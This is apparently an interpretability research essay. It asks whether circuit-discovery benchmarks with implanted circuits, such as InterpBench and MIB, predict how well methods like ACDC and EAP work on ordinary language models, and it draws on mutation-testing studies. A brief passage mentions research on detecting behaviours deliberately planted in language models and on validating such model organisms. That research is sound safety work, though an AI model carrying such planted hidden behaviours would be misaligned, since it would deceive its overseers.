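Studies consistently find that a single mutant rarely behaves like a particular real fault, but that a large set of mutants usually includes some that do. They also find that test suites with very high mutation scores detect more real faults than other suites of the same size. However, the share of seeded faults that a suite detects doesn't reliably estimate the share of real faults it would detect. Seeded faults were harder to detect than real ones in the Siemens suite, about equally hard in Space, and easier in the experiments on prioritisation and fuzzing. Some types of real fault, especially wrong algorithms, have no counterpart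 among ordinary mutants, and adding more mutants of the same kinds wouldn't change that.

This agreement is narrower than the number of studies suggests, because several of them used the same faults. The studies led by Papadakis, Just, Gay and Luo all took faults from the same five Java programs, and the one led by Zhao used a later version of that collection with 17 programs. Namin and Kakarla used the same 38 faults, from a program called Space, as Andrews and colleagues. The Java collection also includes only faults that developers noticed, fixed and could reproduce with a test. Faults that nobody has found yet may resemble mutants less, and studies of known faults can't measure that difference.

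## Do scores on implanted circuits carry over to ordinarily trained models?

Scores on implanted circuits appear to carry over only partly to ordinarily trained models. EAP-IG is among the best methods on both implanted circuits and language models, but other methods rank differently on the two, sometimes very differently. There is also no good basis for treating a recall or false-discovery rate from implanted circuits as an estimate for learned ones. Software researchers could compare seeded faults with hundreds of real ones, but nobody has a comparable collection of learned circuits, so the evidence is limited to a handful of direct comparisons and analogies with software.

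### Lessons from software

Almost all the software studies were about ordinary programs, and none was about circuits, so everything they suggest about circuit discovery is an inference.

Implanted circuits could be either easier or harder to find than learned ones. Seeded faults have been both easier and harder to find than real ones, depending on how researchers made and selected them. Szablewski and colleagues found that the difficulty of detecting behaviours planted in language models also varies with the training method. For circuits, the difference in difficulty probably depends on the discovery method too. An SIIT network performs only one task, which should help every method, but its tiny gradients may hurt EAP without affecting ACDC. If so, no single correction could convert scores on implanted circuits into scores on learned ones. For model organisms, Wang and colleagues recommend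 checking that the planted behaviour is present, that the model has kept its general abilities, and that its outputs still look natural. The check on general abilities has no equivalent in InterpBench, because its networks have no such abilities.

Some learned mechanisms probably have no counterpart among RASP programs, just as some real software faults have none among mutants. Such gaps may remain even when a benchmark starts from a real circuit. InterpBench's simplified IOI network leaves out GPT-2's backup heads and the heads that lower the right answer's logit. Those are some of the parts that a search is most likely to miss, so a high score on this network is little evidence that a method would find them. Adding more RASP programs of the same kinds would not fill this gap.

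Researchers should also compare methods at the same circuit size. In software testing, much of the correlation between detecting mutants and detecting real faults disappeared once researchers compared test suites with the same number of tests. The same could easily happen with circuits. A larger circuit has higher recall and is usually more faithful, whatever network it comes from. Methods that report larger circuits would therefore score higher on both implanted and learned circuits, even if they were no better at choosing edges.

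A few networks may provide most of the information in a benchmark, as a few mutants do in a mutation score. Geng and colleagues found that, across ten InterpBench networks, circuits from ACDC gave the same answer as the whole network 97.9% of the time on average, compared with 86.7% for EAP. Without the two networks on which EAP failed, the averages were 97.9% and 97.7%. Yin and colleagues report a similar pattern for the 16 main networks, where CircuitLasso missed about four more edges than EAP-IG in total. They name only three networks where CircuitLasso missed edges that EAP-IG found. One of the two networks on which EAP failed scales a list of numbers by its maximum. Nobody knows whether language models contain circuits like that one, and so whether EAP's weakness matters in practice.

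Finally, a benchmark could help researchers improve a method even if its scores are poor predictors of performance on ordinary models. In software testing, test suites with very high mutation scores do detect more real faults, although the correlation over the whole range is weak. EAP-IG may be a parallel case. It corrects a specific flaw in EAP, and it beats EAP on InterpBench and on three of the four ordinary tasks that Geng and colleagues tried. This shows that an improvement can be visible on both kinds of network, but not that working on the benchmark would have led to it, because EAP-IG's inventors developed it on language models.

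### How realistic are the InterpBench networks?

Gupta and colleagues compared small networks that researchers had forced to use a mechanism with networks of the same size that learned the task by themselves. They did not test whether scores on small networks trained the ordinary way carry over to language models.

SIIT networks were closer to ordinarily trained networks than compiled networks were in both tests, one of weights and one of ACDC's behaviour. The weight test compared only one matrix, from the first MLP block, in networks for one task (`frac_prevs`). The ACDC test compared how accuracy changed as ACDC rejected more of the network. It covered five tasks, and a larger sample of 11 tasks gave the same result.

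This is reasonable evidence that SIIT networks are more realistic than compiled ones, but it doesn't show that they are realistic enough. Removing more of a network tends to lower its accuracy, so two such curves will usually correlate somewhat even if the networks work differently. The test also can't show whether ACDC finds the right circuit equally often in both, because nobody knows the circuits in the ordinarily trained networks. The most obvious oddity of SIIT networks is their small gradients, and the test covers only ACDC, which doesn't use gradients. Running EAP on the same pairs would have been more informative.

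The networks in these tests also differ from the ones in the benchmark because they lack the extra heads that InterpBench adds outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues gave all of them the same architecture as the compiled network to make the comparison fair. Methods tested on the benchmark have to reject the extra heads, so it would be useful to know whether those heads resemble the idle parts of an ordinary network.

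The penalty that keeps outside components from affecting the answer makes the reference circuit trustworthy, but it may also make the networks slightly less natural. Networks trained without it, using plain IIT, were a little closer to ordinary ones on both tests. Their weight distributions had a divergence of 0.12 from the ordinary network's, compared with 0.16 for SIIT, and their correlation on the ACDC test was 0.86, compared with 0.80. Gupta and colleagues rightly say that these differences are too small to support strong claims.

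### ACDC and EAP change places

The most striking disagreement comes from Seth and colleagues, who released the software library CircuitKIT in July 2026. To check the library, they ran six discovery methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small and counted how many of each method's 15 highest-scoring nodes were among 15 attention heads from the circuit found by hand.

| Method | How it scores nodes | Reference heads found | Recall |
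|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-GP | Like EAP-IG, but along a path that adapts to the model | 10 | 67% |
| EAP | Gradient on the clean prompt | 9 | 60% |
| EAP-IG | Gradients averaged along a straight path | 9 | 60% |
| IBCircuit | Learned mask | 5 | 33% |
| ACDC | Removes edges one at a time | 2 | 13% |
| CD-T | Splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts | 0 | 0% |

Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC performed far better than EAP on InterpBench. Here, EAP finds nine heads and ACDC finds two, barely more than the 1.4 expected from picking 15 of the model's 156 heads and MLP blocks at random.

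This result does not establish that InterpBench ranks the methods backwards. ACDC chooses edges and decides how many to keep, so Seth and colleagues had to convert its result into a fixed number of nodes. They attribute its low score to this conversion. In support of this, ACDC's top 15 included every head in layer 10, which looks more like a side effect of how the nodes were ordered than a finding about GPT-2. They also ran each method with only one random seed.

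The reference circuit is also a problem, because people found it by hand, it contains no MLP blocks, and it includes only 15 of the 26 heads in the published circuit. Of the 15 components CD-T selected, 12 were MLP blocks, so it could not have scored well against this reference. Its circuit was still highly faithful (0.89 with corrupted activations and 1.00 with zero ablation), so some of those MLP blocks may well belong in the true circuit.

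The comparison also depends on the measure, since Gupta and colleagues used AUROC and Seth and colleagues used recall. When Tan and colleagues calculated recall on InterpBench, with circuits no larger than the reference, EAP already scored slightly higher than ACDC, at 59% to 56%. The main change left to explain is therefore ACDC's fall from 56% to 13%, and the conversion to nodes could explain much of it.

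Geng and colleagues made a fairer comparison, though for another purpose. They ran the same four methods on both kinds of network, with 30 seeds each, and made every circuit the same size as the reference. The table shows how often the circuits' answers matched the whole network's or, for Greater-Than, were correct.

| Task | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Subnetwork probing, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
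| Ten InterpBench networks, average | 86.7% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| IOI | 90.5% | 98.1% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Greater-Than | 95.8% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Python documentation strings | 27.9% | 34.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% |
| Acronyms | 84.3% | 83.0% | 85.5% | 33.1% |

ACDC beats EAP on all four ordinary tasks, as it does on InterpBench. The result from CircuitKIT is the exception, which is another reason to suspect its set-up. But InterpBench does not predict the uneven results of subnetwork probing, which ranks second there but first on two of the ordinary tasks and last on the other two, falling to 33% on acronyms. This may be partly because each run was limited to 300 training updates, whereas Gupta and colleagues had used 3,000 passes through the data.

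However, this comparison measures behaviour, not location. On the documentation-string task, even the hand-found circuit matches the whole network on only 34% of answers, so a slightly higher score there doesn't mean much.

Rankings can also differ between studies of the same task in the same model. *S3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2027) also compared methods on IOI in GPT-2, but treated every MLP neuron as a separate node. Its own method, which learns a mask over the nodes, recovered about as much of the hand-found circuit as activation patching, which ablates nodes one at a time. The other methods recovered less, especially the two older ones that also learn a mask. Removing the circuit found by activation patching lowered the model's accuracy by 71%, compared with 13% for a node version of EAP and 0.2% for one of EAP-IG. EAP and EAP-IG had tied in the CircuitKIT test. If the choice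 of nodes can change the ranking within one model, some of the disagreement between rankings on implanted and learned circuits probably isn't caused by implanting.

### Rankings in MIB

*MIB*, the 2025 benchmark, has the widest direct comparison. It tested ten methods, not including ACDC, on a network with an implanted IOI circuit and on ordinary language models performing the same task. On the implanted circuit, it calculated the AUROC for edges. On the language models, it measured the faithfulness of circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and calculated the area between the resulting curve and perfect faithfulness. An area of 0 is best, and random circuits score about 0.75.

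Some methods rank very differently on implanted circuits than on ordinarily trained models. Activation patching had an AUROC of 0.28 on the implanted circuit, below the 0.44 of random scores, but it had the best score of any method on GPT-2, at 0.02 on a measure where lower is better. On Qwen2.5, a more recent model with 0.5 billion parameters, it did badly again, at 0.49.

Ranking the ten methods on each network and correlating the ranks gives a rough measure of agreement.

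| Networks compared | All ten methods | Without activation patching | Also without the two node-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted circuit and GPT-2 | −0.08 | 0.29 | −0.12 |
| Implanted circuit and Qwen2.5 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

When all ten methods are included, their ranking on the implanted circuit predicts their ranking on Qwen2.5 better than their ranking on GPT-2 does. But when activation patching is excluded, the rankings on the two language models are more similar to each other than either is to the ranking on the implanted circuit.

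The last column illustrates the problem with circuit size. MIB counts a node as all its outgoing edges, so methods that choose nodes reach the edge limit quickly and do badly on most networks. This makes the rankings on different networks agree somewhat, for reasons that have little to do with how well the methods locate a mechanism. Among the seven remaining methods, the ranking on the implanted circuit does not predict the ranking on GPT-2 and only weakly predicts the ranking on Qwen2.5.

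All these correlations are very uncertain. Even with ten methods, a correlation of 0.62 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.9, and several of the methods are versions of EAP. Four methods also have the same rounded score on GPT-2. There is also only one implanted network, so its peculiarities can't be distinguished from general features of implanted circuits.

The different measures could account for some of the disagreement. On the implanted circuit, EAP had a slightly higher AUROC when it replaced activations with averages (0.78) than with values from a corrupted prompt (0.73). On GPT-2, where the score is for faithfulness and lower is better, averages did far worse (0.28 compared with 0.03). MIB's faithfulness test uses corrupted prompts, which favours circuits found the same way. AUROC doesn't have this bias, so the reversal may come from the test rather than the network.

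Later entries to MIB can't settle the question because none has a score on the implanted circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes these entries, eight new methods from three teams. The most successful ideas were combining the scores of several methods and discarding edges whose effect changes sign between samples of prompts. The results show how far performance can vary between ordinary models. One method, which scores whole paths from input to output, got 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.57 on Qwen2.5 for the same task. A benchmark with implanted circuits therefore shouldn't have to predict performance on every language model perfectly, since scores on another language model can't do so either.

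### Does failure carry over?

Failure on implanted circuits might be informative even if success proves little. Gupta and colleagues argue that methods unable to find accurate circuits in InterpBench "will not give faithful results" in state-of-the-art language models. They call this a worst-case analysis, but they reason as if InterpBench were an easy case. Its networks are small, each has one task, and the parts of the circuit stand out much more clearly than those of GPT-2's IOI circuit.

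As a general rule, the claim is false. EAP did poorly on InterpBench, and Yin and colleagues measured its average recall there at 30%. In MIB, however, it scored 0.01 on both IOI and arithmetic in Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, which is almost perfect faithfulness. Activation patching is an even clearer exception, since it did worse than random on the implanted IOI circuit and best on the same task in GPT-2. (It was too slow to run on the larger models.)

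These methods may well produce faithful circuits in language models without finding the right edges, because faithfulness doesn't identify a unique circuit. But Gupta and colleagues' prediction was about faithful results, and a weaker prediction about accurate circuits couldn't be checked without knowing the true circuits.

The argument that a method that fails on an easy implanted circuit will also fail on a harder, ordinarily trained model works only if the implanted network is easier in every way that matters to the method. Small gradients break this condition for EAP. Zero ablation also breaks it, because SIIT allows components outside the circuit to contribute a constant that the network needs. It is more defensible to find out why a method failed. If it missed one input of an OR gate, it will probably also miss backup components in language models, because the cause is the same. But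 if it failed because training had flattened the gradients, the failure may be due more to SIIT than to the method.

### A known mechanism or realistic training?

Benchmark makers can't fully avoid a trade-off between realism and certainty about which mechanism a network uses. If they train the network realistically, they can't be sure that it learned the mechanism they expected, but forcing it to use a particular mechanism may make the training or the mechanism unrealistic.

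An optimistic view is that implanting known mechanisms is still progress, because it narrows the problem from ruling out every possible source of error in an interpretability result to making the networks realistic enough. Researchers could work on that step by step, for example by implanting several tasks in one network or adding layer normalisation, and see which changes affect the scores.

The objection is that a score on such a benchmark can't replace ordinary scientific checks, although a score on a test of a language model's abilities sometimes can. A model that answers more exam questions correctly is often useful for that alone, but nobody needs the circuit of a network that adds 1 to every number. A higher score on InterpBench therefore matters only if the method also becomes better at finding circuits that people don't already know.

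The objection seems right for now, given how much the rankings change in MIB. It is a reason not to choose a method by its InterpBench score alone, but we can accept it and still see value in improving the networks. The optimistic view also suggests that we could answer the objection by showing that improvements on implanted circuits come with improvements on learned ones.

### What a coupling study would measure

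Software researchers got that kind of evidence by comparing mutants with real faults in the same programs. An equivalent study for circuits could work like this:

1. Choose tasks that small transformers can learn. For each, train one network ordinarily and another with SIIT, using the same architecture and data. Add some language models to test the step from small networks to large ones.
2. Run many versions of discovery methods on all of them, with the same prompts, type of ablation, units and circuit sizes.
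3. On the implanted circuits, calculate recall and the false-discovery proportion.
4. On the other networks, collect every part that any method reports and test each one by intervention, including with possible backups disabled. Score each method by how many of the confirmed parts it found and how many of its reported parts failed the test.
5. At each circuit size, check whether methods rank in the same order on both kinds of network.

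The fourth step is the hardest. It replaces the missing reference circuit with a pool of candidates, so it can't reveal parts that every method misses. It would still show which of two methods found more of the parts that matter. Researchers could avoid the problem in the smallest networks by testing every component.

The study should also compare ordinary networks with one another to set a realistic target for the fifth step. If the method rankings from two ordinary networks have a correlation of only 0.6, then a correlation of 0.5 between the rankings from an implanted circuit and an ordinary network is a good result.

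Pairs of methods that differ in one respect would be especially useful. For example, if a change to ACDC helps it find both inputs of implanted OR gates, researchers could check whether the new version also reports more backup heads in GPT-2 and whether those heads pass the intervention test. This would be a more direct measure of whether improvements carry over than a correlation between average scores.

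Such a study needs many more methods than MIB had. With 40 versions instead of ten, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.62 would shrink to about 0.4 to 0.8, but it would still understate the uncertainty if many of the versions were closely related.

A partial precedent comes from research on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a synthetic model with 16,384 known features to check whether common quality scores rise when an autoencoder recovers more of those features. It doesn't test whether results on synthetic data carry over to language models, which is the harder part of the problem for circuits too.

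No published study seems to have measured coupling for circuits. Geng and colleagues came closest. They ran the same methods on both kinds of network, with matched sizes and many seeds, but they tested only four methods, used different tasks for the two kinds of network, and scored behaviour instead of location. MIB has more methods and uses the same task for both kinds of network, but it has only one implanted circuit. Running every method submitted to MIB on the implanted network as well would provide more data with little extra work.
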